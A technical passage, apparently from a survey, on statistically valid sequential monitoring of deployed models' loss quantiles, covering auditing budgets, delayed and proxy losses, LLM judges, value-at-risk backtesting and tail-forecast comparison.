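The new detector gained most on small shifts. These experiments tested means, but the same construction works for a quantile, using the beta-binomial wealth against each candidate value of Q(0.95) as the bet. Saha and Ramdas also extend the construction to yes-or-no outcomes that depend on the previous outcome, which would suit exceedances that tend to come in runs.

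### Finding when the change began

After an alarm, the operator knows that something has probably changed, but not when. The date helps identify the software release or new group of users responsible. With CUSUM, a quick estimate of the date is when the gambler who triggered the alarm joined.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a confidence set for the start of a change after any detector raises an alarm. The set includes only times up to the alarm, so it misses the true time if the alarm comes before the change. A detector with a finite average run length raises some alarms before any change, so no method can guarantee that the set contains the true time in 95% of all cases. Saha and Ramdas instead guarantee 95% coverage among alarms that come after the change.

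The method tests every candidate change time t with two bets. If t is too early, the losses between t and the real change look normal, so a gambler who starts at t and bets that the system is still normal makes money. If t is too late, the losses just before t are already bad, so a gambler who places the doubling bet on them in reverse order makes money. The operator removes t once either gambler's wealth reaches 2/(0.05 × r(t)), where r(t) is the probability that the detector would have run as far as t without an alarm if nothing had changed. Simulating the normal system gives r(t).

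In the example, a CUSUM detector with threshold 1,000 has r(t) of about 0.88 at loss 10,000, so the two gamblers need about 45 units. The confidence set then runs from about 230 losses before the true change to about 185 after it. This calculation assumes independent losses and an exceedance rate of at most 5% before the change and at least 10% after it. The set gets wider when the change comes late compared with the average run length, because r(t) is then small, which is another reason to prefer a high threshold.

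### Resetting the detector

An alarm tends to come just after a cluster of bad losses, so an ordinary estimate of the 95th percentile from those losses makes the system look worse than it is. The simplest remedy is to start a new confidence sequence with the first loss after the alarm.

What the operator does with the detector depends on the cause:

- If the alarm was false, the operator sets M back to 0 and keeps the same limit c. Repeated in this way, a detector with threshold b raises at most one false alarm per b losses in the long run.
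- If the system has become worse and the operator repairs it, M also goes back to 0, and monitoring starts with the first loss of the repaired system.
- If the operator decides to accept the new level, c needs a new value from a written standard or a new reference sample, and M restarts from 0 with the losses that come afterwards.

Resets have a larger downside under a lifetime limit, because each new test needs its own share of α, for example 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second and so on. Automatic responses did harm in Han and Qu's experiment, which is another reason for a person to decide what to do after an alarm.

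### Many groups and many metrics

Operators usually monitor more than one stream. If they run a detector with an average run length of 1,000 steps on each of 100 user groups, they could get a false alarm about every ten steps.

A natural goal is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no procedure with a finite average run length can guarantee such a limit at every stopping time. If no stream ever changes and the operator stops at the first alarm, that alarm is false and the false discovery rate is 100%, however long the alarm took.

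*Error over patience* is the error divided by the expected monitoring time. An operator who accepts a false discovery rate of 5% over at most 10,000 steps needs an error over patience of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. The operator can still use the data to decide when to report.

Two procedures meet such a target for K streams at error level α. The first, a Bonferroni rule, raises an alarm for every stream whose e-detector reaches K/α, which limits the expected number of false alarms. The second adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses. It finds the largest r for which at least r streams have reached K/(αr) and raises alarms for the r streams with the highest e-detector values, which limits the false discovery rate.

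For 100 user groups and the budget above, K/α is 20 million. A group whose exceedance rate doubles reaches that threshold after about 810 of its losses, compared with 590 for a single group with the same 5% budget. If ten groups deteriorate together, each needs to reach only 2 million under the second procedure, which takes about 700 losses.

The streams may depend on one another, so the same procedures cover several metrics computed from one case. Each bet on a normal stream must be unfavourable given the past of all the streams, not only its own. The bet on a metric may fail this condition if another metric arrives a day earlier and predicts it.

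In simulations with 100 independent streams, the second procedure found more true changes and reported them sooner than a CUSUM method with a correction for repeated looks. Methods that assume a probability distribution for the time of the change did better when that assumption was correct.

An operator who wants to limit the false discovery rate at each fixed date can multiply the thresholds by the time elapsed. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a 2026 survey, points out that such thresholds are very high by the time a late change occurs, so detecting it can take a long time.

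Separate detectors are also slow to detect a fault that affects every group. If all 100 groups deteriorate at once, a single detector on the pooled losses needs a few hundred losses, or a handful per group. An operator can therefore split the false-alarm budget between a pooled detector and the group detectors, which show where a local problem lies.

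## Monitoring when few true losses are observed

The monitors described so far receive the loss of every case soon after the case itself, but many operators can't supply this. A reviewer may have time for only one case in twenty, a loan may default months after a model approves it, and some users leave without reporting a wrong answer. The remedies differ in how much the operator must assume. Random auditing requires only a random draw that the operator controls, whereas monitoring without any true losses requires the operator to assume that a substitute for them stays accurate while the system changes.

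### Auditing a random share of cases

Suppose the operator sends each case to a reviewer with probability 5%, independently of everything about the case. The gambler bets on the audited losses, and her wealth stays the same on the rest. With a constant bet λ, the expected factor for case i is 1 + 0.05λ(θ(i) − 0.05), so the argument from Jensen's inequality still applies. An alarm therefore applies to the average of θ(i) over all cases, audited or not.

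The operator pays for this in time. The next table counts cases, not audits.

| Event | Every loss observed | 5% of losses audited |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from the doubling bet, true rate 10% | 145 | 2,900 |
| Alarm from the beta-binomial interval, true rate 10% | 255 | 5,100 |
| Finite upper end for Q(0.95) | 160 | 3,200 |
| Clearance from the bet tuned to a true rate of 2% | 247 | 4,940 |

At 100 cases a day, the first alarm takes 29 days instead of a day and a half. After 1,000 cases the operator has about 50 audited losses, and the beta-binomial interval starts near the 80th percentile of the audited sample and has no upper limit. With all 1,000 losses, the interval ran from the 928th to the 970th smallest loss. Auditing at this rate, the operator needs 20,000 cases to match that precision.

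If the audit probability varies between cases, the operator has to weight the losses. An audited case with audit probability π gets weight 1/π and an unaudited case gets 0, so every case has an expected weight of 1. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, build confidence sequences from such weights and explain why the width of the sequences should not depend on the largest weight. If a trial gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group gets it with probability 1/1,000, nearly all the nonzero weights are 5 and a few are 1,000. A bound scaled to 1,000 would be far too wide, so the width of theirs depends on the variance in the data.

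Their band for the whole distribution function assumes a fixed distribution. The bands of Mineiro and Howard and of Hultberg and colleagues for the running-average distribution also accept weights, with no upper limit. Mineiro and Howard prove that the width grows with the sum of the squared weights. With a 5% audit, 1,000 cases yield about 50 weights of 20, whose squares sum to 20,000, compared with 1,000 if every loss were observed. The band is therefore about as wide as one from 50 losses.

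Weighting also adds error because the number of audits is random. If chance produces 5% too many audits, the weighted estimate of F(v) near the 95th percentile is too high by almost 5 percentage points, but the weighted estimate of the exceedance rate is too high by only a quarter of a point. With ideal tuning, the formula of Hultberg and colleagues gives a weighted band at the true 95th percentile of about 0.79 to 0.99 after 20,000 cases and 1,000 audits, compared with 0.894 to 0.981 for their unweighted band on 1,000 losses. Weighting therefore hardly affects alarms, which depend on the upper bound on F(c), but it makes clearances harder, because they depend on the lower bound. An operator with a constant audit rate should instead apply the unweighted band to the audited losses. That band describes the average over audited cases, which differs slightly from the average over all cases if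 losses drift.

### Auditing risky cases more often

Weighting each audited case by 1/π, where π is its probability of being audited, lets auditors check suspicious cases more often. After each audited case, the gambler multiplies her wealth by 1 + (λ/π)(Y − 0.05), where λ sets the size of her bet and Y is 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise. The weights cancel the uneven sampling, so her bet is fair for the whole stream.

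Suppose 10% of cases are exceedances and a simple rule flags 10% of cases. The operator audits flagged cases with probability 25% and the others with probability 1/36, which keeps the overall audit rate at 5%. If 70% of flagged cases and 3.3% of the others are exceedances, the best constant bet triggers an alarm after about 1,550 cases instead of 2,900. If the flag is uninformative, so that 10% of cases in both groups are exceedances, the alarm takes about 4,560 cases, because half the exceedances that the auditors find have a weight of only 4. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports the same trade-off for ordinary intervals, where choosing cases by a model's uncertainty narrows the interval if the uncertainty scores match the model's errors and can widen it if they don't.

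Weighting cannot correct for inputs that have no chance of being audited. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that if auditors see only one region of the inputs, an excess is detectable exactly when the bad cases in that region alone, as a share of all inputs, exceed the limit. If reviewers read only English conversations, and bad English conversations make up 4% of all traffic, a monitor with a 5% limit can never justify an alarm, however many conversations in other languages are bad.

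### Losses that arrive late

A delay that is the same for every case only makes the monitor late, but a delay that depends on the loss can make its results wrong. Suppose a system handles 100 cases a day, exactly 5% of them exceedances. Users complain about an exceedance after two days, while the operator closes a case as harmless after thirty. The first five losses to arrive are then all exceedances, and the doubling bet raises a false alarm even though the system meets its limit.

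The operator can avoid this by betting on cases in order of entry and waiting for each to settle, which takes thirty days in the example. In comparisons between versions, a release can also change how quickly outcomes appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* points out that most anytime-valid methods assume a fixed order of cases, an assumption that such a release breaks. Its method compares the outcomes each version has accumulated by a given date, so it doesn't have to model the outcomes still to come.

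Monitoring is easier when the loss is a waiting time. If the threshold c is 15 minutes, a correction still unfinished after 15 minutes already counts as an exceedance, however long it finally takes, so the monitor is never more than 15 minutes late.

The harder case is *right-censoring*, where observation stops before the event. Suppose that, to save storage, the operator records each correction only up to a random cut-off, which has an 80% chance of being at least 15 minutes. If recording stops at 10 minutes, a 20-minute correction looks the same as an 11-minute one. The remedy is again to weight the records. Each correction recorded as still running at 15 minutes counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, exceedances, and every other record counts as zero, so the expected count per case equals the true exceedance rate.

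Hultberg and colleagues extend this to a band for all values up to a fixed horizon. For one side of the band, they weight each correction with a recorded end by the inverse of the probability of recording it. For the other, they weight each correction still running at v by the inverse of the probability that observation lasts that long. The correction times can drift and depend on the past, but the cut-off must have a known distribution and be independent of the loss given the past. Both conditions hold if the operator draws the cut-off at random, but they fail if users close the window because they are tired of waiting, since the slowest corrections are then the most likely to be cut off.

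In that situation, or when a reviewer can't score an audited case, the operator can still assume the worst case for each decision. Alarms and clearances both stay valid if the operator counts the missing losses as harmless when deciding whether to raise an alarm and as exceedances when deciding whether to clear the system. If more than 5% of losses are missing, the operator won't be able to clear the system.

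### Replacing the loss with a predicted one

For some systems, nobody observes the true losses during deployment. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the deployed model's error from the input. Monitoring the mean of the predicted errors is unreliable, because nobody can check the predictions after the data change. But a poor predictor may still separate the worst cases from the rest, so they count how many predicted errors exceed a threshold.

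The calibration uses labelled reference data to choose two thresholds, one on the true error and one on the predicted error. For each pair of thresholds on a grid, it computes the share of truly bad cases that the prediction flags (power) and the share of flagged cases that are not bad (false discovery proportion). It then selects the pair with the highest power among those with a false discovery proportion of at most 20%. This search also chooses the quantile level, so an operator committed to the 95th percentile has to fix the true-error threshold at c and search only over the predicted-error threshold.

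In the worked example, 5% of reference cases exceed c. Suppose the flag catches 72% of them, which is 3.6% of all cases, and another 0.9% of all cases are false flags. After deployment, the operator sees only the flagged share. If false flags are no more common than in the reference data, the true exceedance rate is at least the flagged share minus 0.9 percentage points. Amoukou and colleagues put a confidence sequence around the flagged share. They raise an alarm when this lower bound, after allowing for sampling error in both samples, exceeds an upper bound on the reference exceedance rate.

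Even with unlimited data, this test misses some harmful changes. If the flag still catches 72% of exceedances, their true rate has to rise above 6.9% before the rate of flagged exceedances passes 5%. A more sensitive version compares that rate with its value in the reference data, 3.6%, instead of with 5%. Its guarantee covers only the rate of flagged exceedances, which can rise just because the flag has become better at catching them.

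The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption about false flags. If a new group of users asks questions that look hard but the system answers well, the flagged share might rise from 4.5% to 10% with no new exceedances. The monitor would then estimate a rate of at least 9.1% and raise a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their data.

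They trained models on data that lacked certain subgroups, then gradually reintroduced those subgroups. The error predictors were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variance in the true errors, but calibration still found thresholds with under 20% false discoveries and a power between 0.4 and 0.9. After the shifts, the false discovery proportion was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. Over all the simulated shifts, the threshold method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor of the mean that used the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They judged each method against a version of itself that had the true errors, so the harmful shifts were not exactly the same for both methods. On US census data from different states and years, the threshold method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its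 alarms were false.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs. The proxy is the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives its preferred answer. The method also needs a weaker assumption. False flags may exceed their reference level by up to the share of all cases in which the proxy misses a high loss, because the two errors offset each other in the flagged share. In the worked example the flag misses high losses in 1.4% of all cases, so false flags could rise from 0.9% to 2.3% without invalidating the bound.

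Adaptation changes the scale of a model's uncertainty, and some methods lower it over time whether or not the answers improve. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each adapted model on the old labelled data and choose a new threshold. Their monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method on heavily corrupted photographs, and raised none on clean ones. It also detected a model that adaptation had damaged so badly that it gave every image the same label.

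The proxy failed for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, because these methods made the uncertainty scores nearly equal for all inputs. The distance between an input and the nearest class centre worked better for them. The assumption was also false throughout one test with an unadapted model and severe corruption. Only true labels can reveal such failures, so an operator who relies on a proxy still needs some audits.

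### Combining many cheap scores with a few true losses

Operators who audit anyway can use the proxy without trusting it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, take a batch of cases at each step, with true losses for a few of them and proxy scores for all. They estimate the mean loss as

Z = (mean true loss, audited) + η × [ (mean proxy score, unaudited) − (mean proxy score, audited) ].

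If a proxy is too harsh, it is equally harsh on average in both groups, so its bias cancels. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the proxy, and it may depend only on earlier batches. Zhang and colleagues put an anytime-valid lower bound on the running mean. They prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds for any proxy as long as the audited cases are a random sample of each batch, although a bad proxy delays the alarm.

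They monitor means and don't discuss quantiles. Extending their theorem to a quantile is an inference, based on the fact that the theorem requires only a loss between 0 and 1. The indicator that a case's loss exceeds c is such a loss, and its proxy is 1 when the cheap score puts the case above c. If the lower bound on the running exceedance rate passes 5%, the 0.95-quantile of the running-average distribution is above c. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the guide to a software package, describes the fixed-threshold version that this requires. *On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) handles quantiles directly, but its intervals are large-sample approximations and require labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same population.

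The published bound of Zhang and colleagues is a poor choice when exceedances are rare. Suppose the true rate is 10%, there are 19 unaudited cases for each audited one, and a judge catches 80% of exceedances and wrongly flags 5% of other cases. The doubling bet needs 145 audited losses without a judge. The bound of Zhang and colleagues needs about 290 on the same labels, even with ideal tuning. Adding the judge with η = 1 raises this to about 390, because the estimate can then range from −1 to 2, and rescaling it to between 0 and 1 cuts the signal to a third.

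A better method bets on the estimate directly and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − 0.05) after each batch. This is valid for the same reason as the exceedance bet, provided λ is at most 1/(0.05 + η). With η at about 0.3, the alarm takes about 100 audited losses, or 2,000 cases instead of 2,900. If the judge catches only 40% of exceedances, the alarm takes about 130 audited losses, so a weak judge shortens the delay only slightly.

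Zhang and colleagues also found modest gains. They monitored a small language model on question-answering tasks, with one true label and fifteen judged answers per step, and made the questions harder from step 200. The running error rate passed the tolerated level at about step 280. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. Across five judges, the average alarm time ranged from step 509 with the weakest to step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

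Other methods combine proxy and true scores differently. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) adds a confidence sequence for the mean proxy score to one for the mean difference between true and proxy scores. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides a budget among several predictors and human labels, but its interval is designed for a single look at the data. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several quantities computed from a language model's annotations and chooses which cases people check.

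### Spending a labelling budget

An adaptive rule can audit rarely until something looks wrong and then audit every case, whereas a constant-rate rule audits just as often when the system is healthy as when it is failing. The adaptive rule stays valid if the gambler decides whether to request a loss before she sees the case and bets only on the losses she requests.

Cao proves that if a rule decides what to label only from earlier labels, its worst-case detection delay is at least about ln(A)/h + 1/b, where A is the alarm threshold, h is the best growth rate of the wealth, and b is the share of cases labelled while the system is safe. The first term is the time needed to collect evidence with every loss labelled. The second is the wait for the next label, since a change can come just after the last one. In the running example, with a threshold of 1,000 and a rate that doubles to 10%, the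 first term is about 330 cases. A 5% labelling budget adds 20 cases and a 0.2% budget adds 500. Auditing a constant 5% of cases would take about 6,600 cases. It is unknown whether any rule based only on past labels reaches the bound.

The inputs can be observed without labelling, but a change in them can't justify an alarm on its own. Cao applied a model trained to predict income in California to two places whose inputs differ from California's by similar amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao's method therefore uses a shift in the inputs only to start intensive labelling, and bases the alarm on the labels.

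In tests on two census tasks, the best of three rules that ignored the inputs took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger to detect harmful input shifts, and the gap grew as the budget shrank. But on one task, with a budget of 0.2%, Cao raised the error rate without changing the inputs, and the trigger missed the change in all 500 runs of 200,000 cases. A rule based on past labels missed it in 2 runs, and a hybrid of the two rules missed it in 49. The trigger also requested more than 99% of labels after the harmless shift to Washington, because the budget limits requests only while the inputs look like the old ones. The hybrid, with a hard cap on daily labels, is the most sensible choice for an operator who can't predict how the system will fail.

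Two related designs apply when the cases are already in storage. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) draws cases at random from the most recent window and keeps labelling until an upper bound on the window's average loss is tight enough for a decision. The bound remains valid even though the results so far determine when labelling stops. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) tests model updates on prompts drawn with replacement from a pool, so a prompt drawn twice needs to be labelled only once.

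### When a language model scores the cases

Many operators use a language model to judge every case and treat its verdicts as true losses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, this judge marks 0.7 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 13%, as wrong. If the true rate doubles to 10%, it marks 16% as wrong. A monitor with a 5% limit would raise an alarm about the healthy system, and the doubling of the true rate would raise the measured rate by only 3 percentage points.

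Operators usually estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a sample, and can then solve for the true rate. This correction fails if the judge's errors change along with the system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one calibration to two models can reverse the comparison between them, with high apparent confidence.

Quantile monitors are especially vulnerable to changes in the judge's catch rate, because they depend on the few worst cases. Suppose 3.75% of cases are moderate exceedances, of which the judge catches 90%, and 1.25% are severe ones, of which it catches 30%, perhaps because they involve subtle fabrications. Overall, it catches 75% of exceedances. If severe failures then rise to 6.25% of cases, the true exceedance rate doubles from 5% to 10%. But the share of cases the judge flags rises only from 3.75% to 5.25%,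 and dividing by the old catch rate gives an estimate of 7%. The correction has the largest error when the new failures are the kind that the judge misses.

If the judge ranked cases exactly as people do, a difference in scale would do no harm, because quantiles depend only on order and the operator could translate c to the judge's scale. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that machine ratings of harm don't reliably preserve the order of human ratings, so it sets its limits on the human scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates separately for different groups of cases, which worked better than a single pair of rates when errors differed between groups. Severity is a natural way to group exceedances, but the operator doesn't know a case's severity until someone has reviewed it.

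Human reviewers make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge calibrated on imperfect labels is calibrated to agree with the reviewer. Known human error rates allow a correction, but only if the judge's mistakes and the reviewer's are independent given the truth. They may not be, because both are likely to miss a subtle fabrication.

The safest use of a judge is therefore as the proxy in the combined estimate, where its errors slow the monitoring but don't invalidate it, or as the flag that decides how often to audit. In both uses, the cases that the judge passes must still have a positive probability of being audited. Routine audits take a long time to measure the judge's miss rate. If 1.25% of cases are severe and the operator audits 5% of all cases, reviewers see about one severe case per 1,600 cases, and at 100 cases a day it takes more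 than a year to collect thirty. An operator who needs the miss rate sooner can write severe cases and mix them into the judge's queue, but this measures the miss rate only for the kinds of failure that the operator thought of.

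## Checking loss quantiles that a model predicts for each case

Some systems predict a separate quantile for each case. For example, a bank reports a daily value-at-risk figure for the next day's losses, and a forecasting model can give a 95th percentile for tomorrow's sales in each shop. The operator needs to know whether each predicted quantile is right for its case.

### A new limit for every loss

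Let c(t) be the limit that the model predicts for case t, and let Y(t) be 1 if loss t is above c(t) and 0 otherwise. If c(t) is at or above the 95th percentile of that loss given everything known beforehand, then Y(t) is 1 with probability at most 5%. The exceedance test requires only this bound, so the limits and the loss distributions may change with every case, and the model may learn from earlier losses, as long as each limit is recorded before its loss arrives. The gambler places the same bets as before, and the alarm at a wealth of 20 indicates that some limits were too low.

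Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, apply this test to banks' risk forecasts. Regulators have traditionally counted the days in a fixed period on which a bank's loss exceeded its value-at-risk forecast, a test that is valid for only one look at the data. *Monitoring Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Forecasts* gives an earlier online alternative, but Wang and colleagues classify it as depending on assumptions about how the losses and forecasts behave. Such assumptions are hard to defend because a regulator rarely knows the bank's model and the portfolio changes daily. Wang and colleagues prove that every suitable bet against a value-at-risk forecast is a mixture of holding cash and buying the exceedance ticket described earlier, so the regulator only has to choose the stake. One of their rules picks the stake that would have earned the most on past payoffs. Another does the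 same after recomputing those payoffs as if the bank had always issued today's forecast.

The same procedure works for expected shortfall. The test then also needs the value-at-risk forecast, which banks report alongside expected shortfall. Ruodu Wang describes a test of 97.5% expected-shortfall forecasts on daily NASDAQ returns from 2005 to 2021. The test rejected forecasts based on past returns alone, and those that assumed normally distributed shocks, within months of the 2007–2008 crisis. It also rejected forecasts with heavier tails, but later. It never rejected a forecast set 10% above the most cautious of these, because it penalises only forecasts that are too low.

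Wang suggests several thresholds, so that moderate wealth prompts closer monitoring and high wealth leads to rejection. The NASDAQ example marks thresholds of 2, 5 and 10. A bank with adequate forecasts can reach a wealth of 2 with probability up to 50%, so reaching 2 justifies little more than closer monitoring.

### A correct average that hides two wrong limits

Suppose a model predicts a 95th percentile of 12 minutes for every correction time. Half the cases are routine, and 1% of those take longer than 12 minutes. The other half are complex, and 9% of those take longer. The overall exceedance rate is 5%, as it should be. But if the times in each group follow an exponential distribution, the true 95th percentiles are about 8 minutes for routine cases and 15 for complex ones. The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases. If complex cases grow to 70% of the traffic, it rises to 6.6%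 even though neither group has changed.

If the cases arrive in random order, a gambler who can't tell the groups apart faces a 5% chance of an exceedance on every case, and no strategy gives her an expected profit. If she can see the group, she can place the Kelly bet for a 9% rate on complex cases, which multiplies her wealth by 1.8 on an exceedance and by 0.958 otherwise. Her wealth reaches 20 after about 218 complex cases, or 436 cases in all. If limits that are too high also count as errors, she can bet against exceedances on routine cases too. With both bets, her wealth reaches 20 after about 156 cases.

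Bets that depend on the type of case can raise false alarms in a test of a single fixed limit. They are appropriate when the model predicts a limit for each case, because the operator wants the limit to be right for every recognisable type of case.

### Bets that use what the auditor knows

The hypothesis in *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) is that each outcome falls at or below its forecast with probability exactly p, given what the auditor knows before that outcome. An auditor with more information therefore tests a stricter hypothesis. In the example, the hypothesis holds for the 12-minute forecast if the auditor sees only past exceedances, but fails if the auditor also sees the group.

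A test that uses less information remains valid for the stricter hypothesis, but it may have no power against violations of it. Antonov and colleagues prove that when a forecast satisfies the less informed auditor's hypothesis, the expected logarithm of the auditor's wealth is never above 0, however badly the forecast violates the stricter hypothesis and however much data the auditor collects. A wholesaler who sees a retailer's total sales but not its promotions calendar could be in this position.

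Their gambler sets each bet from the features of the case,

λ(t) = θ₁φ₁(t) + θ₂φ₂(t) + … ,

where the φ's are features such as price or day of the week, and the θ's are weights. An online learning algorithm updates the weights after each outcome, so every bet still precedes the loss it applies to. The weights also show which features exposed the error.

The paper's detection guarantee does not assume that outcomes are independent. Let m(t) be the true probability, given the features, that outcome t falls at or below the forecast, minus p. When the weights are small enough to keep every bet between −1/2 and 1/2, a bet λ increases log wealth by at least λm(t) − λ² in expectation. This lower bound is called the *edge*. Suppose one fixed set of weights has an edge of at least κ > 0 on every case. The learner's *regret* is the amount by which its log wealth falls short of what those weights would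 have produced. Let n be the number of cases after which κT/2 always exceeds ln 20 plus the regret at time T. For every T from n onwards, the probability that no alarm has come by case T is at most exp(−2κ²T), and the expected alarm time is at most n + 1/(2κ²). Standard algorithms have a regret that grows more slowly than T, so n is finite and the alarm is certain to come.

For a 95th percentile, this guarantee greatly overstates the wait. In the two-group example, the best edge is 0.0004, at a bet of 0.02. Even with no regret, n is about 15,000 cases, and 1/(2κ²) is about 3.1 million. Direct calculation shows that bets capped at 1/2 need only about 200 cases. The bound is loose because it allows for an outcome far more variable than this one. An operator should therefore simulate the waiting time.

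### Experiments with Chronos-2

Antonov and colleagues first generated exceedances that had the right overall rate but depended on the previous outcome. An auditor who bet only on the average rate usually raised no alarm in 1,460 steps, while one who also saw the previous outcome raised an alarm quickly over much of the range they tried. They then simulated 1,000 series of daily sales, each 1,460 days long, and used the true quantiles as forecasts at 99 levels. The false-alarm rates stayed close to 5%.

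The main experiment audited Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model with 120 million parameters, at 21 quantile levels from 1% to 99%. It forecast one day ahead from the previous 365 observations, on two sets of data:

| Data | Series | Forecasts per series | Most revealing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sales | 500 | 1,095 | promotions, price |
| Rossmann stores | 1,115 | 182 to 549, median 391 | promotions, Saturdays |

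On the store data, an auditor who bet only on the average rarely rejected Chronos-2's forecasts at the central quantile levels. Auditors who saw the revealing features rejected them far more often. Chronos-2 had received the same features as inputs, so the errors came from how it used them. A second model, Moirai-2, had substantially higher rejection rates across all features.

An auditor who used every feature did not always reject more often than one who used the single best feature. An operator who doesn't know which feature matters can fund one gambler per feature and average their wealth. Antonov and colleagues did this with 18 gamblers on the store data. In the two-group example, splitting the money 18 ways would lengthen the wait from about 156 cases to about 306.

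As with the earlier intervals, ties need separate treatment, because a test for exactly 95% coverage can raise false alarms when many losses equal the forecast. Antonov and colleagues found this in simulated series with low sales. Their remedy splits the money equally between a bet that too many losses are strictly below the forecast and a bet that too many are above it. The one-sided exceedance test doesn't have this problem.

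These experiments provide less evidence about high percentiles. A typical store has 391 forecast days, so a correct 95th percentile gives a gambler only about twenty exceedances to learn from.

### Comparing two tail forecasts

An operator choosing between two models needs to compare their errors. The usual score for a 95th-percentile forecast, apart from a term that is the same for both models, is 0.05 times the forecast plus any amount by which the loss exceeds it, and lower is better. Suppose the loss is the time a case takes, and model A predicts 12 minutes while model B predicts 15. If the case takes 12 minutes or less, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.75, so A is ahead by 0.15, a lead the operator can compute before the case ends. If the case takes 15 minutes or more, B is ahead by 2.85.

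Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves that the score difference departs from its predictable value only when the loss exceeds at least one of the forecasts. The number of exceedances therefore acts as the sample size. For two forecasts of the (1 − τ)-quantile that are a distance H apart, Coelho constructs one loss distribution under which they are equally good and another under which one is better by an average of Δ. A test that errs with probability at most δ in both situations needs at least

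τ(1 − τ) × (H²/Δ²) × ln(1/(4δ))

cases. Take δ = 0.05 and let Δ be a third of τH, slightly below the typical gap in Coelho's data. The minimum is then about 275 cases for the 95th percentile and 1,430 for the 99th. At the nominal rates, both correspond to about 14 exceedances. The test of a fixed limit shows the same pattern, since detecting a doubled exceedance rate took about 15 exceedances at either percentile.

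Coelho also constructs a confidence sequence for the average score difference. For each candidate value m, a gambler bets that the true average is higher. The logarithm of her wealth is

λ × Σ(d(i) − m) − λ² × Σ g(i)D(i)²,

where d(i) is the score difference on case i, D(i) is its deviation from the predictable value, and g(i) is a correction factor. The two forecasts limit how far D(i) can fall, so the gambler can compute g(i) before the loss arrives, without any assumption about the losses. The penalty grows only on exceedances, because D(i) is 0 on all other cases. Several gamblers with different values of λ share the money, and the lower end of the interval is the largest m they can reject. A second set of gamblers gives the upper end.

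As exceedances become rarer, the number of cases this sequence needs grows at the same rate as the theoretical minimum, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. In simulations with prediction intervals at levels from 80% to 99.5%, it needed a median of 126 to 237 exceedances to separate a distorted forecast from the correct one, and this number did not trend upward at the higher levels. A sequence based only on the range of the score difference needed 50 to 73 times as many cases at the 99.5% level. If the same exceedance counts hold for a single upper limit, the 99th percentile would need roughly 13,000 to 24,000 cases, which is four to eight months at 100 cases a day. The 95th percentile would need about a fifth as many.

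Many analysts use the Diebold–Mariano test, which treats the average score difference as normally distributed. With few exceedances, the lower forecast scores better by a small, steady amount on almost every case, which the test wrongly treats as strong evidence. Coelho simulated two equally good 99% interval forecasts on 250 cases. The test favored the narrower one in 12% of runs, and in 18.6% with heavy-tailed data, against a nominal 2.5%. A bootstrap version largely fixed this, but it has no guarantee at a given sample size. A 99% confidence sequence based on a large-sample approximation did worse, wrongly excluding equality at some point in about 60% of runs. Coelho's own sequence did so in at most 0.1%.

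The exact guarantee requires about two to three times as many cases as the Diebold–Mariano test needs for the same power. In 105 comparisons of real forecasting methods at the 99% level, Coelho's sequence found a winner in 18% and the Diebold–Mariano test in 54%. When Coelho ran both on the first half of the data, all 15 winners that the sequence found were also ahead in the second half, compared with 90% of the 49 that the Diebold–Mariano test found. For expected shortfall, no test can establish that the lower of two forecasts is better without an assumption about the largest losses, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss could reverse the ranking without appearing in the sample.

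### Monitoring the whole predicted distribution

When a model predicts a full distribution for every case, an auditor can check all quantile levels from one number per case. This number, the *probability integral transform* U, is the probability that the model gave to a loss no larger than the one that occurred. For continuous losses, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the model is correct, and the loss exceeds the predicted 95th percentile exactly when U is above 0.95. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses e-values to test this kind of calibration as new inflation figures arrive.

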